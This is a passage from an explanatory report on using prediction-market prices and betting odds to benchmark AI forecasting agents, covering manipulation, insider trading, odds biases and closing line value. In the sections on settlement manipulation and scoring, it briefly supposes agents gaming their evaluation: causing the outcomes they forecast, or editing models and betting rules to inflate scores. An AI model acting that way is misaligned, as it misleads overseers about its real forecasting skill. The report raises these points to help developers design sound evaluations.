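Early field experiments fitted this view. The economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger experiment and got a different result.

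Researchers ran an experiment on Manifold, a site where people trade with a play currency that they could, at the time, turn into charity donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five percentage points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by five in the second, and left the third alone. This opened a ten-point gap between the average prices of the first two groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

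The effect faded faster in busier markets.

| Type of market | Gap after one week (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All markets | 7.5 |
| Some trading in the day before the bet | 4.9 |
| No trading in the day before the bet | 8.1 |
| Question also on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 5.3 |
| Question not on Metaculus | 7.7 |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 6.7 |
| Number of traders below the median | 8.3 |

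Of these three comparisons, only the one for recent trading was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Rasooly and Rozzi then tried 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 and never more than $175. The gap between the groups again shrank but did not disappear over the six days they measured.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on a reward large enough to attract informed traders, and these markets offered very little. Manifold sets prices with a formula instead of an order book. The site holds a reserve of y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the price of "yes" is n/(n + y), and in the common case each trade keeps the product of y and n constant. With 1,000 of each, raising the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 units of the site's currency.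 A trader who knows that 50% is right can expect to make five units by pushing the price back. At the exchange rate at the time, those five units were worth a five-cent donation to charity.

Traders may also take the new price as evidence. In one of Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, each trader's belief becomes a weighted average of their own estimate and the current price. The more weight traders give to the price, the longer a manipulation lasts, and if they rely on it completely, the price never goes back. This could happen in a large market too. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect, but did not test, that an expensive push there might last even longer, because it costs more to undo and looks more like informed trading.

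Pushing a market's price by five percentage points makes it only slightly worse as a yardstick. If the original price was right, the push adds 0.0025 to the market's expected Brier score at first, and about 0.0014 a week later, when 3.75 points of it remain. This increase grows with the square of the price error, so a 20-point push adds 0.04. A developer can reduce the risk by leaving out markets with little recent trading and averaging each price over several hours.

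### Changing the result

A trader who cannot hold a contract's price down may still be able to change what the contract pays. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above the starting price.

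After Polymarket launched the contract on February 12, 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was priced near 50 cents, because a small price movement could then decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted.

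Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the end ordinarily lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time in the manipulated windows when the late trading went against it. Over two months, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. The researchers picked out these accounts by their profits and could not observe what their owners intended.

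The best evidence of manipulation came from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price. From August 14 the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse anyway, but the burst of late trading on Binance also largely disappeared.

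Physical instruments are vulnerable too. Temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on April 15, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Both spikes set the day's high, and Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on it. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that Polymarket users won bets on unexpected spikes both times. France's weather agency told DL News that it had filed a police complaint about tampering, based partly on physical findings on one of its instruments. A model that correctly forecast the air temperature on those days would have been marked wrong.

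These cases matter even if the forecasting agent plays no part in them, because they add errors to the results used to score it. An agent able to act in the world could also make its own forecasts come true. If it has to predict how many people will download a program, it can download the program itself. The safest questions are those whose results would be hard for anyone to change, such as the winner of a major football match or an average taken over a long period.

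Sometimes the facts are clear but people disagree about what the contract means. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market on whether there would be a permanent peace deal. An interim agreement in June 2026 led to a dispute over whether it counted as permanent. Polymarket sends many such disputes to a vote among owners of a digital token called UMA. Owners with more tokens get more votes, and they can vote even if they also own the contract in dispute.

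The price then includes a forecast of how people will read the rules. Suppose an agreement has a 90% chance of being signed and, if signed, a 70% chance of counting under the rules, so the contract is worth 63 cents. A model that forecasts 90% may be right about the agreement, but its expected Brier score on the contract is 0.306, worse than the market's 0.233. The developer should give the model the full settlement rules and decide in advance how to handle disputed questions.

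### Traders with private information

Insider trading usually makes a price more accurate, and therefore harder to match for a model that has only public information. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, settled a case against a former White House teleprompter operator. According to Renshaw at Reuters, the operator used advance access to the president's speeches to trade Kalshi contracts on which words the president would say. The settlement required him to repay $107,539 in profits and pay a $65,000 penalty.

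Suppose a president uses a certain word in 30% of speeches, and nothing public indicates which ones. The best forecast from public information is 30% every time, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. If someone who has read each speech in advance moves the price to 90% when the word is there and 10% when it isn't, the market scores 0.01. A model that forecasts 30% trails the market by 0.20, even though nobody could expect to do better with the same information. Losing to such a market is therefore little evidence that a model lacks skill. Beating it would still be impressive if the model didn't have the private information too.

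Banning insider trading does not remove all private information from prices. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that, under the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, trading on information the public doesn't have is generally illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. For example, a company can usually trade on its own private research about the harvest.

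Levin and colleagues distinguish this from trading on an event that the trader can influence. Foley & Lardner (2026), a law firm, describes a CFTC settlement with a former congressman over trades of that kind. He agreed to pay $35,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Kalshi's rules go further than the law. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* quotes a rule that bars anyone with any influence on an outcome, "no matter the scale", from trading on it. A developer could apply the same rule to an agent by removing any question whose outcome the agent could influence.

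### When AI traders set the price

Market prices are a useful outside check partly because many people with different information help set them. If similar AI models do much of the trading, a forecasting model may agree with the price because it shares the traders' mistakes.

The amount of trading done by AI models is hard to measure. Rasooly and Rozzi write that bots, or automated trading programs, do "a large portion" of the trading on Manifold, but they give no figure, and a bot may follow simple rules without using a language model. Polymarket's blockchain shows what each account bought and sold, but not whether a person or a program controlled it.

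Simple arithmetic shows why the answer matters. Suppose the price is the average of n traders' estimates, each with a typical error of s, and any two traders' errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of the price is:

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If a price were the simple average of 100 traders' estimates, each typically off by ten percentage points, it would typically be off by one point if their errors were uncorrelated and by about seven if the correlation were 0.5. In the second case, the 100 traders together would be about as accurate as two independent ones. Real prices give more weight to richer and more confident traders, but shared errors limit their accuracy in the same way.

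The gain over the market cannot reveal an error that the model and the market share. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, but a misleading news story leads both the AI traders and the model to estimate 60%. The model's gain is zero, yet both have an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than the best possible forecast. Someone who sees through the story can make money by correcting the price, as Hanson and Oprea argue, but only if they trade in this market. The developer can look for shared errors by checking the market's own record, for example whether events priced at 60% happen about 60% of the time. This takes many results, because a ten-point error is hard to detect in a few dozen events.

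AI traders can also make market prices harder to beat over time. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) tested how well language models predict share price reactions to company earnings announcements. The models' predictions, combined with a standard measure of how surprising the earnings were, explained between 11% and 16% of the variation in returns. Koijen and Levy warn that the value of such a technology is likely to change as markets adapt to it. If many traders start using the same models, prices will already reflect the models' predictions, and a model's gain over the market will shrink even though its forecasts are as good as before. A developer who compares this year's agent with last year's should therefore run both on the same events against the same prices.

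## How accurate closing odds are

The second premise is that the market price is close to the best probability available. Economists have tested sports odds on hundreds of thousands of bets, but often to see whether anyone could have made money. A developer who wants to use the odds as a yardstick needs a stricter test.

*Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2024) distinguishes weak from strong efficiency, following the economists Richard Thaler and William Ziemba. A market is weakly efficient if no bet makes money on average, and strongly efficient if every bet on an event has the same expected return.

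A market can offer no profitable bets and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a tennis player has a 10% chance of winning, and a bookmaker offers odds of 8.00 on that player and 1.08 on the opponent. A bet on the outsider loses an average of 20 cents per dollar and a bet on the favourite loses about 3 cents, so neither is profitable. Proportional normalisation, which assumes equal losses, turns these odds into probabilities of 11.9% and 88.1%. Over many such matches, a model that forecasts 10% will have a better Brier score than the market. Odds used as a yardstick must therefore either be strongly efficient, with the same expected loss on every bet, or be corrected for the differences.

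### Longshots and favourites in European football

Hegarty and Whelan found that odds on European football matches fall short of strong efficiency, in a study published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. They analysed 84,230 matches in 22 leagues across 11 countries, from the 2011/12 season to 2021/22. They averaged the closing odds across bookmakers, removed the margin by proportional normalisation, and sorted all 252,690 possible bets on a home win, draw or away win into ten equal groups by implied probability.

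Bets in the lowest group had an average implied probability of 14% and lost 17 cents per dollar, while those in the highest group averaged 63% and lost 2 cents. Losses grew fastest among the least likely outcomes. The margin in the odds implied an average loss of 6.5%, but betting a dollar on every outcome of every match lost 7.8%.

In their 2024 paper, Hegarty and Whelan fitted a straight line to results from the same number of matches over the same seasons:

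actual chance ≈ 1.075 × normalised probability − 0.025

Outcomes with a 14% probability under the normalised odds happened about 12.6% of the time, and those with a 63% probability happened about 65.2% of the time. The odds were still close to weakly efficient, since even the bets at the shortest 1% of odds lost money, returning 99.7 cents per dollar.

These errors are small, but a program could exploit them without any information about football beyond the odds. For a match with normalised probabilities of 63%, 22% and 15%, the formula gives 65.2%, 21.2% and 13.6%. If the formula is right, the new forecast's expected Brier score is about 0.0008 better than the market's. A developer would need around 7,000 such matches for that improvement to be two standard errors above zero. Over several seasons, though, a program that only applies this formula to the bookmakers' odds would look like a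 model that beats them.

Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2020), in *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market*, found no such bias in 16,407 English matches, where returns on favourites and longshots did not differ significantly. But they compared results with the raw inverse odds, and Hegarty and Whelan show that this method tends to hide the bias. If a 7% margin is spread evenly, the inverse odds are 64.2% for a 60% chance and 10.7% for a 10% chance. The favourite falls 4.2 points short of its inverse odds and the longshot only 0.7, so favourites look more overpriced than longshots even in a strongly efficient market. This offsets the real bias, which makes longshots overpriced. On the European matches, switching from normalised probabilities to inverse odds reduced the measured bias from 0.075 to 0.009, which was not significantly different from zero.

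Favourite-longshot bias differs between sports. *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, reports it in tennis, horse racing, golf, ice hockey and American football, but not in US bookmakers' odds on basketball and baseball. *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?* (Krieger and Shank, 2026) reports the opposite bias in American football. Betting $110 on every favourite to win lost an average of $4.53 per game, while betting on every underdog lost less than a cent. A developer should therefore estimate the correction separately for each sport, using seasons before the test period.

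### The same matches in another market

Hegarty and Whelan also looked at Asian handicap betting on the same 84,230 matches. An Asian handicap subtracts goals from the stronger team's score before the bookmaker settles the bets. With a handicap of 1.5, a bet on the stronger team pays only if it wins by two or more, and a bet on the weaker team pays otherwise. With a handicap of 1, everyone gets their money back if the stronger team wins by one goal. A handicap of 1.25 puts half the stake on a handicap of 1 and half on a handicap of 1.5.

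The possible refund makes it harder to turn the odds into probabilities, because there are three outcomes and only two prices. Hegarty and Whelan found that neither the odds nor the season helped predict which matches would end in refunds. They therefore used the average refund rate for each type of handicap, which was 28.3% for whole-goal handicaps. Suppose the handicap is one goal, with odds of 1.90 on the stronger team and 2.00 on the weaker. The remaining 71.7% divides into a 36.8% chance that the stronger team wins by two or more and a 34.9% chance that it fails to win. At those probabilities, either bet returns an average of 98.2 cents per dollar.

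Probabilities calculated this way matched the results closely. Bettors lost an average of 3.6%, the same as the odds implied, and bets on longshots did not lose more than bets on favourites. Handicaps make matches more even, so this market has few extreme longshots, but the difference from ordinary betting remains when bets with similar probabilities are compared. In ordinary betting, bets on outcomes with an implied probability of 26% lost 9.4%, and those at 48% lost 6.1%. Over the same range, Asian handicap bets lost 3.5% at the low end and 4.1% at the high end.

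Hegarty and Whelan think the explanation is who runs each market and who bets there. Sharp bookmakers, which welcome informed bettors, take most of their football bets as Asian handicaps, so a bettor who spots a mispriced longshot in that market can bet heavily against it until the odds change. Soft bookmakers, which turn such customers away, dominate ordinary home, draw and away betting. They also offer Asian handicaps, but for these they largely copy the sharp bookmakers' odds and add a higher margin. Hegarty and Whelan did not test this explanation directly.

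A soft bookmaker may know the right probability and still offer skewed odds. In a model Whelan uses, bettors disagree about an outcome's chances, and the most optimistic overestimate them by about six percentage points. If the true chance is 10%, someone who believes it is 16% will accept odds as low as 6.25, which return an average of 62.5 cents per dollar bet. If the true chance is 60%, someone who believes it is 66% will accept odds no lower than about 1.52, which return an average of 91 cents. A bookmaker with little competition can therefore take a much larger margin on longshots, whereas competition would force those odds up.

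Some skew is unavoidable. If a favourite has a 97% chance of winning, an average loss of 5% would require decimal odds of 0.98, and even winning bettors would lose money. Data Golf, a golf statistics site, makes a similar point to argue that unequal returns are sensible pricing, not a mistake. Even if that is right, the developer still has to undo the skew before using the odds as forecasts.

Bookmakers with different policies also quote different prices. Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues found in *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets* that bettors can sometimes guarantee a profit by betting on every outcome across different bookmakers. Bookmakers that seldom change their odds keep informed bettors from taking this profit, so a wrong price can last until kickoff. A model may therefore beat such a bookmaker's closing odds only because the bookmaker kept informed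 bettors from correcting them.

Asian handicap odds would be a better yardstick in this respect, but a developer cannot compare them directly with forecasts of a home win, draw or away win, and the model would have to forecast the margin of victory. Half-goal handicaps are the easiest to use because they never lead to refunds. Of the 84,230 matches, 20,762 had a half-goal handicap.

### How the conversion can decide the winner

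With ordinary odds, the developer has to choose how to remove the margin. Proportional normalisation takes the same percentage off all the inverse odds, while other methods take a larger percentage off those of longshots.

The power method raises every inverse to the same power:

pᵢ = (1/oᵢ)ᵏ

The number k is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shin's method assumes that a share z of bettors have inside information, and that the bookmaker sets odds to protect itself from them:

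pᵢ = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)(1/oᵢ)²/S) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

Here S is the sum of the inverse odds, and again z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Goto and colleagues propose a method that assumes the bookmaker wants to be equally confident of a profit on every outcome. In its simplest form it is:

pᵢ = 1/oᵢ − c√(1 − 1/oᵢ)

The number c is the same for every outcome in the match. The table shows the results of all four methods for odds of 1.25 for a home win, 6.00 for a draw and 11.00 for an away win, which have a margin of 5.8%.

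| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 75.6% | 15.8% | 8.6% |
| Shin | 77.5% | 15.0% | 7.6% |
| Power | 78.4% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| Goto and colleagues | 78.9% | 14.4% | 6.7% |

The methods' probabilities for the favourite differ by up to 3.3 percentage points. In the earlier match, which was more even and had a 2.5% margin, the proportional and Shin methods differed by about 0.2 points.

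Suppose the power method gives the true probabilities for this match, and a model overrates the favourite by forecasting 80%, 13% and 7%. The model's expected Brier score is still 0.0008 better than that of the proportional probabilities, which underrate the favourite by even more. It is 0.0002 worse than Shin's and 0.0004 worse than the power method's. Whether the model beats the market therefore depends on which formula the developer chose to convert the odds into probabilities.

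Goto and colleagues tested these methods on 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, using odds from five bookmakers. The table gives the log loss for three of them, where lower is better.

| Method | Bet365 | Interwetten | Pinnacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.00372 | 1.00575 | 1.00449 |
| Shin | 1.00336 | 1.00477 | 1.00432 |
| Power | 1.00334 | 1.00455 | 1.00431 |
| Goto and colleagues | 1.00341 | 1.00449 | 1.00428 |

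Proportional normalisation came last at every bookmaker, including the two not in the table. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) reports that earlier research also favoured Shin's method over proportional normalisation. A model with a log loss of 1.0035 on the Bet365 matches would beat the bookmaker's odds under proportional normalisation and lose to them under the other three methods. Interwetten's odds score 0.0013 worse than Pinnacle's in the top row, but a better conversion removes most of that gap.

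These differences matter only when a model and the market score almost the same. In Pitcan's Serie A test, the team-rating model's log loss was 0.024 worse than the market's, about 60 times the difference between the proportional and power methods at Bet365.

Pinnacle's odds also had some longshot bias. To measure the bias, Goto and colleagues raised the probabilities implied by the odds to a power, rescaled them to add up to 1, and found the power that best fitted past results. A power of 1 means no bias. Pinnacle's was 1.06, the lowest of the five bookmakers, and Interwetten's was 1.15, the highest.

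None of the corrections is right for every outcome. Draws are usually longshots, but they show less longshot bias, so methods that lower the probability of every longshot tend to predict too few draws. Proportional normalisation predicted about the right number. An agent could find this pattern too and slightly beat corrected odds just by raising the probability of a draw.

The developer can guard against such gains by adding a second model that uses only the odds. This model would learn the best correction from earlier seasons, with a separate adjustment for draws, and then forecast the test matches. If the agent's model beats the raw odds but not the odds-only model, its lead probably comes from the conversion. The developer should also choose the conversion method before seeing any scores, since trying all four and reporting the most favorable comparison would be another form of search.

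### What the odds contain that a rating lacks

Despite these biases, closing odds are hard to match with a model built from past results. Whelan gave every team in a database of European football an Elo rating, the chess-style rating that Oak's tennis model also used, and tuned the ratings to predict results as well as possible. The ratings explained 9.1% of the variation in match results, while normalised average odds explained 12.1%. Adding the ratings to the odds raised the second figure by only 0.03 percentage points, so the odds already contained nearly all the useful information in the ratings. Elo is a simple system, and a better model would leave a smaller gap.

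Bookmakers can also respond to events for which a model has almost no data. When football resumed without crowds during the Covid pandemic, nobody knew how much of the home advantage, previously about a quarter of a goal per match, would remain. Whelan and Hegarty (2023), in *The Wisdom of No Crowds*, compared results in the top English, German, Italian and Spanish leagues with the goal differences implied by Asian handicap odds, and found that the odds adjusted quickly. According to Whelan's slides, the first handicaps for these matches implied that home advantage had halved, which proved almost exactly right once enough matches had been played to measure it.

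Odds sometimes omit public information. Ramirez, Reade and Singleton (2023), in *Betting on a buzz*, used visits to tennis players' Wikipedia pages to find matches that bookmakers had mispriced. Elaad and colleagues found that most individual bookmakers could have improved their odds by looking at their competitors' odds, though the missing information explained at most 0.1% of the variation in their forecasting errors. Combining several bookmakers' odds is an easy way to include this missing information.

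### Whether the last price is the best one

People usually choose closing odds because they should contain everything in earlier odds plus the latest news. Whelan's figures for 1,120 Premier League matches and his basketball data mostly support this. The odds predicted results gradually better as kickoff approached, but they already contained most of the useful information a day or two before.

In *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, Simon (2024) found exceptions in baseball by following four bookmakers' odds from opening to closing for 3,681 Major League games. For weekend day games, the odds at the start of the game were significantly less accurate than the odds 90 minutes earlier. The odds also tended to move too far towards one team and then part of the way back. Simple betting strategies would have made a significant profit on these games, which counts against even weak efficiency.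 But strategies that work on past games often stop working, either because the original profit was luck or because bookmakers adapt.

*Improving Prediction Market Forecasts by Detecting and Correcting Possible Over-reaction* also describes bettors overreacting to changes in odds, and proposes a correction. The implied probability tends to be too high when odds have been shortening and too low when they have been lengthening.

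In Japanese horse racing, the final odds err in the other direction. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues studied 20 years of races in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (2025). The betting was parimutuel, where all bets go into a pool, the organiser keeps a share (20% in these races), and the winners divide the rest. The odds keep changing until betting closes, so people don't know what odds they will get when they bet.

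Bettors placed nearly half of the money in the last five minutes. Hanyu and colleagues compared horses with similar final odds and found that those whose odds had just fallen did better than the rest. A 10% fall in the last five minutes was associated with an extra return of 3.4 yen per 100 yen bet. If all bets lost the same 20% on average, a horse at final odds of 10.00 would have an 8% chance of winning, and the extra return would correspond to a chance of about 8.3%. Changes in odds before the last five minutes showed no such pattern in a simple comparison.

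This is probably because well-informed bettors wait until the end to avoid giving away what they know. By then it is too late for anyone else to respond, so the final odds move in the right direction but not far enough. Bettors could not simply have profited from this, because they would have needed to know the final odds before betting. But a forecaster that receives the full record of odds after betting closes could raise a horse's probability whenever its odds fell late, and so beat the final odds without any other information about the horses.

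The result may not apply to football bookmakers or betting exchanges, where bettors know the odds they are getting and can respond to a wrong price. The direction of the error also differs between baseball and racing, so a developer cannot correct for late movements with one general rule. If the agent's model has access to earlier prices, the odds-only model it is compared with should have them too.

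### Signs that Pinnacle's odds have become less accurate

Many bettors treat Pinnacle's closing odds as the best available estimate of true probabilities. *A view from the Pinnacle*, a newsletter article, tests whether the odds still deserve this reputation. The author took football odds from a public archive kept by the gambling writer Joseph Buchdahl, removed Pinnacle's margin with the power method, and simulated a $1 bet whenever another bookmaker offered better odds than Pinnacle's corrected ones. For example, if Pinnacle's corrected odds give a team a 50% chance and another bookmaker offers 2.10, the expected profit is 5% of the stake. If Pinnacle's probabilities are right, the actual profit over many such bets should be close to the expected profit.

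From the 2019/20 season onwards, 23,418 of these bets returned 3.5%, against an expected 4.3%. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the 6,806 bets since the start of 2023/24, which returned 1.9% against an expected 4.2%. This implies that the earlier bets returned about 4.2% against an expected 4.3%. The author concludes that Pinnacle's closing odds are no longer a reliable guide in Europe's main leagues.

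One of the article's three possible explanations is that Pinnacle has become worse at setting odds. Another, which the author takes from Buchdahl, is that arbitrage bettors are pushing the odds the wrong way. These bettors back one outcome at a soft bookmaker whose odds are too high, then bet on the other outcomes at Pinnacle to lock in a profit. Their bets move Pinnacle's odds even if they have no opinion about the match.

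The remaining strong explanation is luck. At odds of 3.00, the return on 6,806 bets has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. Even if Pinnacle's probabilities were perfect, a shortfall of 2.3 points or more would happen about one time in eleven, and more often at longer odds. The author also chose 2023/24 as the starting point after seeing where the graph turned down, which makes a bad run easier to find. In the same archive, bets on the three English divisions below the Premier League did better than expected, returning 7.5% rather than 4.0%.

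So the decline may not be real, but the best bookmaker won't necessarily stay the best or be the best in every sport. In Goto and colleagues' data, Pinnacle's odds had a higher log loss than Bet365's under all four methods, which does not fit its reputation, although the two bookmakers' records may not cover exactly the same matches. In golf, Data Golf reports that betting at random with Pinnacle lost 3.7% in 2019–2020 and 5.6% in 2022, and that bettors consider another bookmaker, Betcris, the sharpest.

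Higher losses for bettors do not necessarily mean less accurate odds. Betcris has one of the highest margins in golf, and Goto and colleagues found no significant relationship between margin and accuracy across five football bookmakers and many seasons. A developer therefore has to check accuracy by comparing each bookmaker's recent probabilities with the results and with other bookmakers' odds on the same matches. Otherwise an agent's gain over the market could grow between seasons only because the odds got worse.

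## Closing line value

Bettors who want to know whether they have skill often compare the odds they took with the closing odds on the same bet. The percentage difference is the closing line value, or CLV:

CLV = odds taken / closing odds − 1

Suppose someone backs a tennis player at odds of 2.10, and the odds fall to 2.00 by the start of the match. The CLV is 2.10/2.00 − 1, or +5%, so a winning bet pays 5% more than the same bet placed at the last minute.

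The bet may still be a poor one, because closing odds contain the bookmaker's margin. If the opponent closes at 1.83, the inverses of the two closing odds add up to 1.046. Dividing by that sum gives the player a 47.8% chance of winning. The expected return on the bet is then 2.10 × 0.4778 − 1, or only +0.3%. This is the margin-free version of CLV:

margin-free CLV = odds taken × implied closing probability − 1

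With proportional normalisation, the margin-adjusted CLV equals (1 + CLV)/S − 1, where CLV is the ordinary value and S is the sum of the inverse closing odds. In the example, the ordinary CLV has to exceed 4.6% before the bettor can expect a profit.

Ordinary CLV can also be positive when nobody has learned anything. If a bookmaker offers 2.00 on both players and later cuts both prices to 1.91, every early bet has an ordinary CLV of +4.7% and a margin-free CLV of zero, whichever player it backs.

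A forecasting model produces probabilities, not bets, so measuring its CLV also requires a betting rule. For example, the rule could be to bet whenever the model's probability multiplied by the odds exceeds 1.05. The average CLV then depends on both the model and the rule, so an agent that can edit either one can change the score.

The formula also requires a closing price for exactly the same bet. In American point-spread betting, bookmakers usually change the number of points instead of the odds. Someone who backs a basketball team with a six-point head start may find that the bookmaker offers only two points at the close. *Modelled closing line for tracked bets* (2026), a design document from the odds data service Odds-API.io, proposes estimating the missing closing price. A program would fit a probability distribution for the score difference to the closing odds that do exist, then calculate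 the fair odds for the six-point bet. The service would label such prices as estimates and reject any that are too far from a real quote.

### How many bets it takes

The main attraction of CLV is that a real advantage should show up sooner in price movements than in results, because odds usually move by a few per cent, while an even-money bet wins or loses the whole stake.

Suppose a developer wants a test that a worthless set of bets passes only 5% of the time, and that a set with a real edge passes 80% of the time. The number of bets needed is about:

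6.18 × (s/e)²

Here e is the average edge per bet and s is the standard deviation of whatever the developer measures. For an edge of 2% and results with a standard deviation of 1, the test needs about 15,500 bets. If the developer instead measures price movements with a standard deviation of 0.06, the test needs only 56 bets.

The 0.06 figure is an assumption, and published figures are higher. In *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*, Buchdahl gives a typical value of about 0.1 and says that as few as 50 bets may be enough for someone who consistently beats the close. He wrote the article for a company that sells alerts about changes in Pinnacle's odds.

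In *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, the economist Tobias Moskowitz measured the movements from opening to closing odds in the NBA. The standard deviation of these movements was 0.135 for bets on the winner and much higher for bets on the point spread and on total points, but those last two figures depend on how he converted changes in points into changes in price.

| What the developer measures | Standard deviation | Bets needed to detect a 2% edge |
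|---|---|---|
| Results of even-money bets | 1.00 | 15,500 |
| Price movements, assumed | 0.06 | 56 |
| Price movements, Buchdahl's typical value | 0.10 | 155 |
| NBA price movements, bets on the winner | 0.135 | 280 |
| NBA price movements, point spread | 0.289 | 1,290 |
| NBA price movements, total points | 0.359 | 1,990 |

Even the number of bets in the last row is far smaller than a test based on results would require. But these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the whole edge appears in the closing price. If the market corrects only half of the original mistake, the average CLV is 1% instead of 2%, and the developer needs four times as many bets.

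The formula also works best when no single bet accounts for much of the total CLV. In Moskowitz's data, most NBA odds hardly moved and a few moved enormously, so a sample of 56 bets could get most of its CLV from one late injury. Similarly, in American football, the economist Steven Levitt found that Tuesday's point spread was within one point of the spread at Sunday's kickoff in 90% of games. Bets on the same team with ten bookmakers are also not independent tests, because the same news moves all the odds.

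### Whether beating the close means making money

The professional bettor Spanky says he would rather lose a bet that beat the closing line than win one that didn't. The argument is that luck in results evens out over thousands of bets, while the closing odds are the best available estimate of each bet's true chance of winning. By this reasoning, a bettor with positive closing line value should carry on even after six months of losses.

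Buchdahl makes the same case for margin-free CLV. If it averages 5%, he expects a long-run profit of 5%. As evidence that Pinnacle's odds are accurate enough for this, he reports the results of nearly 20,000 bets chosen by comparing other bookmakers' odds with Pinnacle's. They made 3.4%, against an expected 4.0%, a difference small enough for luck to explain easily. However, the bets were chosen using Pinnacle's odds before the close, so they are only indirect evidence about closing odds.

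In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, Whelan tested the claim on 3,670 NBA games from the 2022/23 to 2024/25 seasons. He collected odds on the winner from about ten American bookmakers per game at six times, from a day before each game to ten minutes before, with 34,944 quotes at each time. He used the median of the bookmakers' last quotes as the closing line. He then sorted the earlier quotes into ten equal groups by CLV and calculated what a bettor would have made from each group.

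About half the quotes had positive CLV, and these did better than the rest. But three of the five groups with positive CLV made no profit. The best group made 11.4%, while the second-best made only 0.2% with an average CLV of 5%.

The bookmakers' margin explains most of this. Whelan puts the average loss on an NBA bet at 4.5%, so a bet with 5% CLV should return 1.05 × 0.955 − 1, or about +0.3%, which is very close to the actual 0.2%. His results are evidence against relying on ordinary CLV, but they support the margin-free version, at least in a market where he found no favourite-longshot bias.

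Bettors cannot choose only bets from the best group, because a bet's CLV isn't known until the market closes. Bets at quotes from a full day before the game made 16% in the best group and lost 25% in the worst. Someone who bets early without knowing which way the odds will move gets a mixture of both.

In a 2021 podcast that Whelan quotes, Spanky accepted that the margin matters, saying of the closing line, "You gotta beat it enough to overcome the bookmaker's vig" (the margin). Whelan thinks online advice often omits this condition, and notes that some of the websites giving the advice earn a share of their readers' losses.

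### Predicting prices is different from predicting results

Closing line value (CLV) measures how well a set of bets predicts the closing odds. It measures forecasting skill only to the extent that those odds are right, so it cannot show that a model forecasts better than the closing odds.

Suppose the odds on a team stay at 2.00 until kickoff, with no margin, and its true chance of winning is 55% rather than the 50% implied by the odds. Bets based on a model that forecasts 55% will make an average profit of 10%, but their CLV will be zero because the odds never move. An agent that keeps only the edits that raise CLV would reject this model. Buchdahl concedes that bettors with new forecasting models may show no CLV at first, until bookmakers notice their bets and adjust the odds.

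A model can also have positive CLV and be less accurate than the odds it bets against. Suppose that a day before kickoff, the odds on every home team are 2.00 with no margin, which implies a 50% chance of winning. The true chance is 50% in nine matches out of ten and 60% in the tenth. A crude model forecasts 60% for every home team and bets on them all. By kickoff, only the mispriced odds have changed, falling to 1.67, which gives those bets a CLV of 20%. The model's average CLV is 2%, and so is its expected profit. Yet its expected Brier score is 0.008 worse than that of the day-old odds, because it is wrong about 90% of the matches and they are wrong about only 10%.

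*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows how to exploit this difference between profit and accuracy by training models to make different mistakes from the market. This may suit a bettor, but a developer who wants accurate probabilities should not use CLV or profit as the agent's main score.

Closing Line, a baseball prediction service that treats CLV as its most important measure, describes a real case of the same conflict in its *Methodology*. The service trained a final step to correct its model's probabilities. This step improved the Brier score but reduced the simulated return by 1.2 to 9 percentage points on the bets the service would place, so the service turned it off.

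### When the odds move too far

CLV is also misleading if bettors push the closing odds past the right price. Moskowitz tested for this in nearly 60,000 games from the main American basketball, football, baseball and ice hockey leagues, up to 2013. He compared each bet's change in value between opening and closing with its return from closing to the result. If closing odds were accurate, the change in value would not help to predict the return.

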